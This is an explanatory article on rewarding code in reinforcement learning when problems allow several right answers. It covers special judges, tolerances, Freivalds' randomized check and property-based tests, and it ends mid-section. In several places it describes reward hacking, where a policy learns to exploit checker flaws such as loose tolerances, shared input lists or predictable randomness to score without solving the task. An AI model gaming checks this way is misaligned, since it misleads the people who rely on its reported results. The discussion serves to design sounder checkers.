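# Checking code without a fixed answer: special judges and property-based, metamorphic and differential tests in reinforcement learning

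## Why can a correct program fail its tests?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the model being trained, usually called the policy, is a large language model that can already write programs. It writes several programs for each programming problem, and a computer runs each one on a set of test inputs. The computer converts the results into a number, called the reward, without anyone reading the programs. The training algorithm then uses the reward to adjust the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, describe this kind of training as a standard step in improving language models at coding.

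Much then depends on the checker, the program that decides whether to accept a candidate's output. The simplest checker uses exact match: it stores a reference answer for each test input, usually the output of a program that the test's author trusts, and accepts an output only if it equals the reference answer apart from spacing. This works well when a problem has one right answer, but many problems have several, and exact match can then reject a correct program. *ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates, based on a language model's classification, that about one in seven problems in a large training set either have several right answers or need a numerical tolerance. The alternatives to exact match are behavioural checks, which test stated conditions, or compare runs or programs, without matching a stored answer.

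### From test results to reward

In the notation of Li and colleagues, a problem has K tests, and a program's pass rate is the share of them it passes. The conventional binary reward is 1 if the pass rate is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a program that passes 49 of 50 tests gets the same reward as one that crashes on the first line.

Li and colleagues trained three base models, sampling 16 programs per problem, with either a binary reward for passing every test or partial credit equal to the share of tests passed. In their main configuration, partial credit sped up early training, but across models and algorithms it did not reliably produce a better final model. With Qwen3-4B, a single sampled program passed all the tests 46.4% of the time after training with the binary reward and 44.2% after training with partial credit. They attribute the lack of a reliable gain to the pass rate being a poor measure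 of how close a program is to being right, since a crude brute-force program can pass most tests while a nearly correct one fails most of them. There is therefore a decent case for keeping the binary reward, but it scores a correct program as a failure if the checker wrongly rejects its output on even one test.

Recent papers differ on whether to use raw test results as the reward. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) describes pass-or-fail feedback as noisy, because some problems had too few tests to cover the ways a program can go wrong. The developers trained a second neural network on the test results and used its scores as the reward, which worked better than the raw results on their in-house problem sets. Seven months later, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, rewarded code by running it on predefined test cases. It left neural reward models out of its reasoning tasks, arguing that they invite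 reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task. Removing the reward model avoids that weakness but makes training depend more on the checker, because the policy is now rewarded directly on the checker's results.

### Six valid orders and one stored answer

Take a small scheduling problem. There are four tasks, numbered 1 to 4. Task 1 must come before task 2, and task 3 before task 4. The program has to print the tasks in any order that respects both rules. In the language of graphs this is a topological order of a graph with edges 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, and there are six of them:

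1 2 3 4, 1 3 2 4, 1 3 4 2, 3 1 2 4, 3 1 4 2, 3 4 1 2.

The textbook method is to pick a task with no incoming edges, print it, remove its outgoing edges and repeat. At the start both 1 and 3 qualify, and the problem allows either to go first. A program that always takes the smallest available number prints 1 2 3 4. One that keeps the available tasks in a queue prints 1 3 2 4, or 3 1 4 2 if it scans the tasks from the highest number to the lowest. One that keeps them in a stack, last in and first out, prints 3 4 1 2. All four orders are correct, and a competent programmer might write code that produces any of them.

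Now suppose the reference answer is 1 2 3 4. Such answers typically come from running one trusted solution on the test input, which is how Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, a collection of contest problems with rebuilt tests, produced theirs. The stored output therefore carries the tie-breaking habit of whoever wrote the trusted solution. Exact match accepts the first program and rejects the other three. (Had the problem asked for the order that puts the smallest available number first, exact match would be the right check and the other three programs really would be wrong.)

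A false negative is a correct solution that the check rejects, and a false positive is an incorrect solution that it accepts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that the check accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects. If the policy wrote these four correct programs and four faulty ones, and exact match rejected all the faulty ones, exact match would have a TPR of 25% and a TNR of 100%.

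That perfect TNR is partly luck. A program that ignores the edges and prints the numbers from 1 upwards would print 1 2 3 4 on this input, and exact match would accept it. So would any other reasonable checker, because the output is a valid order. Only a further test would expose the program, such as a graph in which task 2 must precede task 1. Better output comparison fixes false negatives caused by tie-breaking, but it can't fix false positives like this one, which come from the choice of inputs.

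A correct program can also fail when a problem asks for a decimal number within a stated tolerance. Zheng and colleagues group these problems with those that have many answers, because string comparison cannot judge either kind. Another cause is an invalid test input. Wang and colleagues use the example of topological sorting, where the problem promises a graph without cycles, but an automatic process that alters existing inputs can easily produce one in which task 1 waits for task 2 and task 2 waits for task 1. No valid order exists, but the trusted solution still prints something, which becomes the reference answer. A correct program then fails because it behaves differently on the forbidden input. Wang and colleagues found that invalid inputs were among the main reasons for wrong verdicts in the older collection they set out to repair, and that these inputs can make correct programs fail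 and incorrect ones pass.

### What the rejection does to the update

The raw reward of 0 or 1 does not go straight into the training update. *DeepSeek-R1* and much of the work after it use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each program with the others that the policy wrote for the same problem. The result of the comparison is the program's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

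The update makes a program more likely in future if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16 and Zheng and colleagues used groups of eight, so the group of eight programs above is a realistic size.

Under exact match, one of the eight programs gets a reward of 1, so the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. If the check accepts any valid order, four programs get a reward of 1, and the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

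| Program | Output | Advantage, exact match | Advantage, any valid order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, smallest first | 1 2 3 4 | +2.65 | +1 |
| Correct, queue | 1 3 2 4 | −0.38 | +1 |
| Correct, queue, scanned from the top | 3 1 4 2 | −0.38 | +1 |
| Correct, stack | 3 4 1 2 | −0.38 | +1 |
| Four faulty programs | invalid orders | −0.38 each | −1 each |

Under exact match, the three other correct programs are pushed down as much as the faulty ones, because nothing in the update distinguishes them. The accepted program is pushed up much more than it would be in the other column, because fewer programs pass. That push reinforces both solving the problem and taking the smallest number first, which the problem does not require.

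The four correct programs still have a positive total advantage under exact match, about +1.5. The total is +4 when the check accepts them all, so exact match leaves the signal for correctness a little under two-fifths as strong. If the policy had happened to write no smallest-first program, all eight rewards and advantages would be 0, and the group would contribute nothing. If each of four correct programs independently had a one-in-four chance of matching the stored tie-break, this would happen in about 32% of such groups.

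Variants of the algorithm do not remove the problem. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, note that one variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation. The advantages then become +0.875 for the accepted program and −0.125 for everything else, so the three rejected correct programs still get the same advantage as the faulty ones. Partial credit would reward them for passing the tests that have a single answer, but they would still rank below an equally correct program with the favoured tie-break. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage in real training depends more on whether the policy can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs.

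### Method, output and requirement

A check can fix the method, the output or the requirement, and a policy's freedom to depart from what the check's author had in mind depends on which of these it fixes. It is easy to assume that a check leaves one of them open when it only leaves another open.

Ordinary tests already allow any method. Exact match checks only what a program prints, so a solution that uses an unfamiliar algorithm earns full reward if its output matches the expected output. DeepSeek-AI deliberately allowed the same freedom in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It based the accuracy reward only on the final result because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could find. For programs, the choice of method matters in practice because contest problems limit time and memory. A program that tries every possible order of a thousand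 tasks will fail even if its logic is sound.

Exact match accepts only one output, which a person or trusted program must produce beforehand. A check that accepts any order respecting the edges can reward an order that its author never saw. This matters little for four tasks, but it matters more in problems where there are too many valid outputs to list, or where nobody has yet found a good one.

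The requirement stays fixed in both cases. Whoever writes "each task must come after the tasks it depends on" decides what counts as success, and the checker enforces that decision even if it was unwise. Suppose the four tasks are steps in building a piece of software, and the team needs the same order on every machine. The edges don't express that need, and no automatic check can supply a requirement that its author left out, so the checker will reward a program whose order changes from one run to the next. Gupta and Joshi distinguish the reward a designer intends from the reward a checker emits, and they point out that even formal proof leaves a gap between them. Lean, a system that verifies mathematical proofs by machine, can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem somebody wanted solved.

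### The oracle problem

Software testers faced these problems decades before anyone trained a language model. They call whatever distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect an oracle, a term that goes back to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker wrote about programs she called non-testable. People write such a program to find an answer they do not have, so they cannot check its output against that answer. The difficulty of getting a usable oracle is called the test oracle problem, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) is the standard survey of it.

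Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function that takes a record of inputs and observed responses and returns true or false. The function may be partial, meaning that it returns no verdict for some records. They measure it against the ground truth, an ideal oracle that is always right but unavailable outside trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is truly correct (no false positives), and complete if it accepts everything that is truly correct (no false negatives). In general, no oracle is both. In the scheduling example, exact match is sound for the single output, since 1 2 3 4 is a valid order, but it is badly incomplete. It is not sound for the program as a whole, because it accepts the incorrect program that counts upwards.

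In the survey, a person looks at the output as a last resort when no automatic oracle is adequate. Reinforcement learning produces too many outputs for that. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 10,400 training steps with 512 outputs each for its first model, or more than five million outputs. The oracle therefore has to be a program, and each of the four kinds of behavioural check builds that program from something other than a stored answer.

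A special judge, which comes from programming contests, checks the output against the conditions of one particular problem. Here, it checks that all four tasks appear exactly once and that every edge points forwards. Property-based testing states a condition that must hold for every valid input, then generates many inputs, usually at random, to try to find one that breaks it. It can be used even when no test cases exist. For example, *Option-GRPO* (2026), a method for training models to use unfamiliar software libraries, gives 0.7 to a program that only runs and returns the right type of value, and the full 1.0 only to one that passes automatically generated property tests.

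Metamorphic testing runs the same program on related inputs and checks that the outputs are related as they should be. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program for the exponential function, whose results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1, which can be checked without knowing either correct result. Differential testing runs a second program on the same input, in place of a known answer, and examines any difference in behaviour. For the scheduling problem, though, simply comparing the two outputs would again fail correct programs, because a correct queue and a correct stack give different outputs.

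## How does a special judge assess an answer nobody wrote down?

Many programming contest problems are like the scheduling one, and organisers write a special judge for each, usually with testlib, a single-file C++ library. MikeMirzayanov writes in the library's introduction on the contest website Codeforces that every Codeforces round uses it, as do the International Olympiad in Informatics and regional contests of the ICPC, a competition for university teams.

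### Generators, validators and checkers

A contest problem comes with several small programs besides the jury's own solution. The generator creates the test inputs, since nobody can type a graph with 100,000 edges by hand. The validator reads a finished input and confirms that it obeys the problem's constraints. MikeMirzayanov advises making it as strict as possible, down to stray spaces and leading zeros. The checker judges what the contestant's program printed. OI Wiki, a handbook for olympiad contestants, uses the name "special judge" for this last job. (Some problems also need an interactor, which exchanges messages with the contestant's program while it runs.)

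For the scheduling problem, a generator could shuffle the tasks into a hidden order and draw edges only from earlier tasks to later ones, which rules out cycles. The validator should still check for cycles, because generators can have bugs. Even professionals make mistakes. Wang and colleagues, for example, mention an incorrect test in Problem J of the 2007 ICPC World Finals.

The checker normally does not check that the input is valid. If the input graph had a cycle, a checker that accepts only valid orders would reject every output, and the policy would learn nothing from that problem.

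### Three files and five verdicts

A testlib checker takes the names of three files: the test input, the contestant's output and the jury's answer. The judging system Yandex.Contest gives its checkers the same three. The third file need not contain a correct answer. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a specification for contest problems, allows it to contain instructions for the checker in any format, or to be empty.

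Zlobober's Codeforces guide to writing checkers lists five verdicts. OK means the output is correct and, where the problem asks for a best answer, optimal. Wrong Answer means it isn't. Presentation Error means the output breaks the required format, though Codeforces is replacing this verdict with Wrong Answer because the two are hard to tell apart. Partially Correct carries a score. Fail means there is a problem on the jury's side, either because the checker hit an internal error, the jury's answer is incorrect, or the contestant found a better answer than the jury did.

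Kattis uses unusual exit codes, the numbers a program returns when it stops, to distinguish a checker's verdicts from its malfunctions. A checker returns 42 to accept an answer and 43 to reject it. Any other number, including 0, means that the checker did not work properly and the judging system must alert the contest staff. For example, a Java program returns 1 when it crashes, so the crash can't be mistaken for a verdict.

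A contest has a jury to investigate a Fail, but a training run usually has nobody to do so, so whoever writes the reward code has to decide beforehand what reward a Fail gets. Giving 0 to everything except OK penalises a program that finds a better answer than the jury's, while giving 1 to everything except Wrong Answer rewards a program that crashes the checker. It is safer to leave the program out of the update and save the test for a person to review.

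### Checking a topological order

The special judge for the scheduling problem never needs the jury's answer. It works as follows:

1. Read the number of tasks, n, and the list of edges from the input.
2. Read n numbers from the contestant's output. Reject any number outside the range 1 to n and any number that has already appeared. Record each task's position.
3. Confirm that the output ends there.
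4. For each edge from u to v, reject the output unless u's position is smaller than v's.
5. Accept.

If the output is 3 1 4 2, task 1 is in position 2 and task 2 is in position 4, so the edge from 1 to 2 points forwards. Task 3 is in position 1 and task 4 is in position 3, so the edge from 3 to 4 does too, and the checker accepts the output. The same few lines of code accept all six valid orders, and their running time grows in proportion to the number of tasks and edges.

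The tests for repeated and out-of-range numbers matter as much as the edge test. Suppose the checker skips the test for repeated numbers and every position starts at 0. It then accepts the output 1 2 4 4, which leaves out task 3. Task 3's position is still 0, which is smaller than task 4's, so the edge from 3 to 4 seems to point forwards. Zlobober warns that some contestant will surely print −42 where the checker expects an array index, and a checker without a range test may then crash.

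### Checking a shortest path

A shortest path also has to be the best of its kind, so its checker needs more than the problem's conditions. Zlobober's worked example asks for the heaviest path between two points of a graph, and the same design handles the shortest path if the final comparison is reversed. Here is a slightly altered version of that graph, in which the program must get from point 1 to point 4:

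| Edge | Length |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4 |
| 2–4 | 2 |
| 1–4 | 6 |
| 1–3 | 5 |
| 3–4 | 3 |

The paths 1 4 and 1 2 4 tie for shortest, with length 6. Suppose the problem asks for the length and any path that achieves it. The checker first compares the printed length with the jury's and rejects the output if the printed length is larger. It then checks that the path starts at 1, ends at 4 and has an edge joining each point to the next, and that the edge lengths add up to the printed length. If the output passes these checks, the verdict is OK when the length equals the jury's and Fail when it is smaller, because the contestant has then found a shorter path than the jury.

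The path is a witness, the part of an output that lets a checker confirm a claim. A program that prints 6 with the path 1 3 4 fails because those edges add up to 8. One that prints 6 with 1 2 3 4 fails because no edge joins 2 and 3. If the problem had asked only for the length, the checker would have had no path to check, and a lucky guess of 6 would have passed.

Zlobober also shows a deliberately bad checker, which requires the contestant's value to equal the jury's. If the jury's solution had a bug and stored the path 1 3 4 with length 8, this checker would mark a correct answer of 6 as wrong. The recommended version uses one function to follow the path in both the jury's file and the contestant's. An invalid path produces Wrong Answer if it came from the contestant and Fail if it came from the jury.

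The bad checker has another flaw that the guide doesn't mention. It adds up the jury's path using a C++ operation that creates any missing table entry and sets it to 0. If the jury's path used an edge that doesn't exist, the checker would add that edge to its own copy of the graph, and a contestant could then use it.

Mistakes like this also occur outside tutorials. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) reports a logical flaw in a checker from LEDA, a commercial library of graph and geometry algorithms. In *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, Rizkallah formally proves that a shortest-path checker is correct. Contest setters have an easier safeguard, since Kattis' format lets them store wrong outputs that the checker must reject.

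### Checking a real number

For decimal answers the checker does use the jury's value, but it accepts a band around it. Write s for the submitted number, a for the jury's number and ε for the tolerance. Kattis defines the two usual conditions as:

absolute error: |s − a| ≤ ε

relative error: |s − a| ≤ ε|a|

When a problem allows either absolute or relative error, the number only has to meet one of the two conditions. If ε is the same for both, the number passes when |s − a| ≤ ε × max(1, |a|). NWERC's *Jury Advice* (2025), written for contestants at a European regional contest, gives two examples with ε equal to one millionth. If the correct answer is 0.005, the absolute condition is looser, and anything from 0.004999 to 0.005001 passes. If the correct answer is 5000, the relative condition is looser, and anything from 4999.995 to 5000.005 passes.

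Each problem has its own tolerance, and ICPC (2024) promises contestants that the problem statement will give it. A carelessly chosen tolerance can let wrong programs pass. One checker from the University of Waterloo allows a relative error of one millionth or an absolute error of 0.1. That may be sensible for a problem with large answers, but if a test's correct answer were 0.05, a program that always prints 0 would pass that test.

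Kattis warns about outputs that mix whole numbers and decimals, because its default checker applies the error tolerance to both. With a relative tolerance of one millionth, a program can print 5,000,001 and pass when the correct count is 5,000,000. Such problems need a custom checker if the count must be exact.

A checker can also mishandle NaN ("not a number"), a special value that a program can produce by dividing zero by zero. Any "less than" or "greater than" comparison with NaN is false. A checker that accepts an answer when the error is at most ε therefore rejects NaN, but one that rejects an answer only when the error is greater than ε accepts it.

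The jury's answer also has rounding error. If it is 0.4 millionths too high and a contestant's is 0.7 millionths too low, the two differ by 1.1 millionths. The contestant then fails a tolerance of one millionth, even though their answer is within one millionth of the true value. Setters should therefore compute the jury's answer much more precisely than they ask contestants to compute theirs.

### Six special judges from one season

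Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, had to write special judges for USACO-Judge, a benchmark that measures how well models can tell correct programs from incorrect ones. It uses 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), which publishes its tests and official solutions but not its validators or checkers. A standard comparison is enough for 33 of the problems, because each has only one correct output. The other six (15%) needed custom checkers. That is close to the one in seven that Zheng and colleagues estimated for their training set, although their estimate also counts problems that only need a numerical tolerance.

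Three of the six judges mostly replay or test what the program printed, much like the topological-order checker. One simulates the submitted keystrokes and compares the result with a target string. Another carries out the submitted swaps, checks that their number is within the limit and inspects the final string. The third, for a puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, checks the submitted ordering and each speaker's label against every directional claim.

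Two other judges, like the shortest-path checker, confirm the best value and then check the submitted solution that should achieve it. In one problem, the program must defeat a set of targets in as few attacks as possible. The judge confirms the number of attacks, then replays them to check that every target's health reaches zero. The other judge confirms the reported optimum and checks that the submitted assignment of positions produces valid "square" subsequences, which consist of the same part twice in a row.

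In the sixth problem, the program must print an array that matches a list of facts about minimums, maximums, sums and bitwise combinations, or state that no such array exists. The judge can easily test an array against the list, but a claim that none exists is harder to check because it comes with no array to test.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

These judges can check an answer without searching for one themselves. Mukund (2015) illustrates the difference between checking and searching with homework that asks a student to factorise the product of two large primes. Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the primes, but the teacher can check the student's answer with one multiplication.

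Mehlhorn's *Certifying Algorithms* describes programs that return their answer together with a witness that makes the answer easy to verify. For example, a program might decide whether two colours are enough to colour a graph so that every edge joins different colours. If they are, the program returns the colouring. If not, it returns a cycle with an odd number of edges, which can't be coloured this way because the two colours would have to alternate around it. Mehlhorn points out that testers can check such a program on every input, not only on those whose answers they already know.

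*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995), which first appeared at a conference in 1989, describes a different kind of checker that works even when a program prints only its answer. The checker may run the program again on other inputs. It must accept with high probability if the program is correct on all inputs, and reject with high probability if the program is wrong on the input being checked, however the program behaves on other inputs. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, contrasts this probabilistic guarantee for one input with formal verification, which proves a program correct on all inputs before it runs.

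A randomized test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 can check a matrix product with far fewer multiplications than recomputing it would take. Suppose a program receives two n × n matrices, A and B, and prints a matrix C that should equal AB. Recomputing the product by the textbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test instead picks a random vector r, with each entry 0 or 1, and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or about 3n² multiplications of individual numbers.

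Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The true product has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), but the program prints (2, 1) and (4, 4). There are four possible random vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | No |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 4) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (3, 7) | (3, 8) | Yes |

The test misses the error half the time, and it never misses any error more often than that. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if Dr is zero, which requires row i of D times r to be zero. With every other entry of r fixed, changing entry j from 0 to 1 changes that product by a nonzero amount, so at most one of the two values makes it zero.

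When the test is repeated with fresh random vectors, the chances of missing an error multiply, so k rounds bring the chance down to at most 2⁻ᵏ in time proportional to kn², according to lecture notes from the University of Washington's *CSE525*. After 20 rounds, a wrong matrix passes with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the textbook product. Below about 60 rows, recomputing the product takes fewer multiplications than 20 rounds.

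In exact arithmetic, this checker never rejects a correct product. With decimals it needs a tolerance, because the two sides round differently. The guarantee also depends on r being unpredictable when the program prints C. A program that could predict the random vectors could compute A(Br) for each one and print a wrong matrix that passes the check.

*Maverick* (2026), a paper on verifying language-model computations that another machine performs, describes a stronger version that draws the entries of r from a finite field, a finite set of numbers with its own exact arithmetic. A single round then errs with probability at most one divided by the size of the field. *Maverick* also notes that for a matrix times a single vector, the test takes as much work as the calculation itself.

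Nobody seems to have found an equally fast test that doesn't use randomness. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) describes such a test as elusive, and *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) takes up the same question. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) gives a non-random method that takes about n² steps, but it works only when the product has at most one wrong entry. A one-in-a-million chance of error is acceptable when the test is used to compute a reward.

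### When the best answer is the jury's

The shortest-path checker proves that a path exists and has the stated length, but it relies on the jury's answer to rule out a shorter one. If the jury's program and the contestant's both miss the true shortest path and output paths of the same length, the checker accepts a wrong answer. It catches the jury's mistake only when a contestant finds a shorter path.

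For some problems, a second witness can replace the jury's answer. Mehlhorn lists several pairs in which each solution certifies the other, including shortest paths and "potential functions". A potential function gives every point a number, with 0 at the start of the path, so that the numbers at the two ends of an edge differ by at most the edge's length. The number at the destination is then a lower bound on the length of every path, because the numbers along a path can rise by no more than the length of each edge. In the graph above, the numbers 0, 4, 5 and 6 for points 1 to 4 satisfy the rule on all five edges. No path from 1 to 4 can therefore be shorter than 6, so a path of length 6 must be a shortest one.

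However, the problem has to ask for these numbers, or the checker has to compute them by solving the shortest-path problem itself. For many harder optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, nobody knows a short proof of optimality that works in every case. The jury's value is then the best available standard, and a policy that matches it gets full reward whether or not its answer is optimal.

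### When the answer is "no solution"

Many problems ask for a solution or the word NO if none exists. Zlobober recommends the same design for these, with one function that reads both the jury's file and the contestant's. If the contestant's witness is invalid, the verdict is Wrong Answer. Otherwise there are four cases:

| Jury's answer | Contestant's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| YES, valid witness | YES, valid witness | OK |
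| YES, valid witness | NO | Wrong Answer |
| NO | YES, valid witness | Fail |
| NO | NO | OK |

In the first three cases, the checker can test a solution that somebody has supplied. In the last case nobody has supplied one, so the verdict depends entirely on the jury being right. A program that always prints NO passes every test of this last kind, so the test set needs at least one input with a solution.

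Some NO answers have short proofs. A loop with an odd number of points proves that two colours aren't enough to colour a graph, and a cycle of dependencies among tasks proves that no valid schedule exists. Anyone can check a route that visits every point of a graph exactly once by following it, but nobody has found a general way to write a short proof that no such route exists, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

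When no short witness is known, a checker can sometimes verify an answer by rerunning the program. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Such a renaming is a witness that the graphs are isomorphic, but nobody knows a type of short witness that works for every pair that isn't. Suppose a program outputs that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its point names and runs the program to test whether the result is isomorphic to G. A correct program answers yes when the checker picked G and no when it picked H. If the graphs are in fact isomorphic, the shuffled graph carries no information about which one the checker picked, so the program's answer matches the pick only half the time. Twenty rounds again bring the error down to about one in a million. Kattis' format supports this, since a checker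 can order further runs of a submission with new inputs, but every round adds another run to the computation needed for the reward.

### When the check is itself a hard problem

Graph isomorphism can also make an answer hard to check. Suppose a problem asks for ten graphs with some property, no two of which can be made identical by renaming their points. The checker has to test every pair for isomorphism, and no known method is guaranteed to do this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. Problem setters can keep the graphs small or choose a different question.

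Mehlhorn divides the check of a sorting program's output into two conditions. The output must be in order, which one pass over it can confirm, and it must contain exactly the original items, which is provably as hard to check as sorting. The checker may therefore save no time over solving the problem again, though this does little harm in practice because sorting is fast.

In geometry problems, the difficulty is precision. Suppose a program has to join given points into a polygon whose sides don't cross. The checker tests for crossings by repeatedly computing which side of a line a point lies on, from the sign of a difference between two products. For the line from (0, 0) to (1,000,000,000, 999,999,999) and the point (999,999,999, 999,999,998), the exact difference is −1, so the point lies just off the line. Double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, rounds both products to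 the same number and gives 0, which would mean the point is on the line. The checker can then reject a valid polygon or accept an invalid one. Exact integer arithmetic fixes this case.

It doesn't help when the program prints its own decimals. If circles have to fit into a box without overlapping, some may touch in the best arrangement, and rounding their printed positions can make them overlap slightly. The checker has to allow some overlap or it will reject the best solution, but a program can use the same allowance to gain slightly more room than the rules permit.

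Comparing path lengths in the plane can be hard even when the points have whole-number coordinates. Each length is a sum of square roots, and two different sums can be extremely close. No known polynomial-time method always decides which of two such sums is larger. A shortest-path checker therefore usually uses a tolerance, and it can't distinguish the shortest path from a longer one within that tolerance.

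## How does property-based testing check a program?

A special judge checks a program's output, but someone still has to choose the inputs. In an SE Radio interview, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a maintainer of the Python testing library Hypothesis, describes choosing inputs and checking results as the two problems every software test has to solve. In property-based testing, the tester writes code for the condition to check, called the property, and a library generates random inputs.

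Property-based testing became popular through QuickCheck, a Haskell library of about 300 lines (Claessen and Hughes, 2000). The Hypothesis library brought it to Python.

### From a property to a counterexample

Write f for the program and x for an input. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define the claim under test roughly as follows:

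for every x, if pre(x) then P(x, f(x))

The precondition, pre(x), means that x is a valid input. P is the property, which can refer to both the input and the output. There are usually too many valid inputs to try them all, so the test tries a random sample:

1. A generator draws an input.
2. If the input breaks the precondition, the library discards it and draws another.
3. The program runs on the input.
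4. The library evaluates the property, which is either true or false.
5. If it is false, the library looks for a smaller input that also fails, and reports that one. If nothing fails after a set number of inputs, the program passes. The default number is 100 in both QuickCheck and Hypothesis.

Claessen and Hughes begin with a function that reverses a list. It obeys three laws, in which ++ joins two lists:

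reverse [x] = [x]

reverse (xs ++ ys) = reverse ys ++ reverse xs

reverse (reverse xs) = xs

Only one function satisfies both of the first two laws. Any list can be made by joining one-item lists. The second law requires the function to put these in the opposite order, and the first requires it to leave each one unchanged. The third law is much weaker, because a function that returns its input unchanged also satisfies it.

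Claessen and Hughes also give an example of a mistaken law. If the tester writes the right-hand side of the second law as reverse xs ++ reverse ys, QuickCheck can refute it on the first test, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. Reversing the joined list gives [1, −2, 2], but the mistaken right-hand side gives [2, 1, −2].

Random inputs that make a program fail are often long, and most of their contents have nothing to do with the fault. Andy Gill, an early QuickCheck user, therefore added a function that lists smaller variants of a failing input for the library to try, a process testers call shrinking. Suppose a sorting program wrongly removes duplicates and fails on [7, −3, 12, 7, 0]. It still fails after the library removes the 12, the −3 and the 0 in turn. Removing either 7 would make the test pass, so the library stops at [7, 7], which makes the fault easy to see.

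De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2027), in *Property-based testing in Python*, test an addition function that subtracts whenever its first number is above 10,000. They check whether swapping the two numbers changes the result, and Hypothesis reports the failing pair 10,001 and 1. The first number is the smallest that triggers the bug. The second can't be 0, because adding and subtracting 0 give the same result.

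A training run can skip shrinking because the reward depends only on whether the program passes or fails. Shrinking still helps a person find out why a check rejected a program that looks correct.

### Specifying a sort

For a program that sorts numbers, the obvious property to check is that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this property for every input, because an empty list is in order, so testing more inputs won't expose the error. Naziri and colleagues give a subtler example, a sorting program that drops some of the elements.

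The missing condition is the other half of Mehlhorn's check, that the output contains exactly the original items, each the same number of times. Such an output is called a permutation of the input. It is easy to write a weaker condition by mistake. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, suggest comparing the set of items before and after sorting, but a set ignores repeats. Comparing the lengths as well still isn't enough, as some possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3] show:

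| Output | In order | Same set | Same length | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Yes | No | No | No |
| [1, 3] | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| [1, 1, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| [3, 1, 3] | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last output is both in order and a permutation of the input. Any list of whole numbers has exactly one output that meets both conditions, because the smallest number must come first, the smallest of the rest second, and so on.

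A specification is complete if every output that satisfies it is correct, and partial if some wrong outputs also satisfy it. (Barr and colleagues use "complete" differently for oracles. They would call an oracle based on a complete specification "sound", because it accepts no wrong output.) A complete specification can still allow many outputs. For example, the special judge's conditions for the scheduling problem are complete and allow six.

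### What an ordered permutation leaves out

The two conditions are enough only when equal items are interchangeable. Suppose the program sorts people by score, and the input is Ann with 2, Bo with 1 and Cy with 2. Two outputs meet both conditions (Bo, Ann, Cy) and (Bo, Cy, Ann). If the task requires a stable sort, which keeps tied items in their original order, only the first is correct, because Ann came before Cy in the input. To check this, the tester can number the records before sorting and add a third condition that these numbers increase within each group of equal scores.

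These checks also leave out running time. A simple insertion sort makes about n²/4 comparisons on a random list of n items. That is about 600 for a list of 50, which takes no noticeable time, but 250 billion for a list of a million. If the generator draws only short lists, a program that is far too slow for the real task will still pass. A time limit helps only if some inputs are large enough for a slow program to exceed it. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared property tests with ordinary example tests and counted any run over 15 seconds as a detected bug. Hypothesis has a default limit of 200 milliseconds, but de Oliveira and colleagues found that 65 of the 90 tests that changed this setting switched the limit off.

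A flaw in the test code can also let a faulty program pass. A Python function receives the caller's list itself, so a faulty sort could empty that list and return another empty one. If the test then compares the output with the input, both lists are empty and both conditions hold. The test has to copy the input before it calls the function. Contest judges avoid this problem by running each program as a separate process. Such flaws matter more in training than in ordinary testing because a policy may learn to exploit them.

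### Kinds of property

*How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) compares five general ways of writing properties, using one data structure and eight buggy variants of it. Four common kinds of property differ in how many wrong programs pass them.

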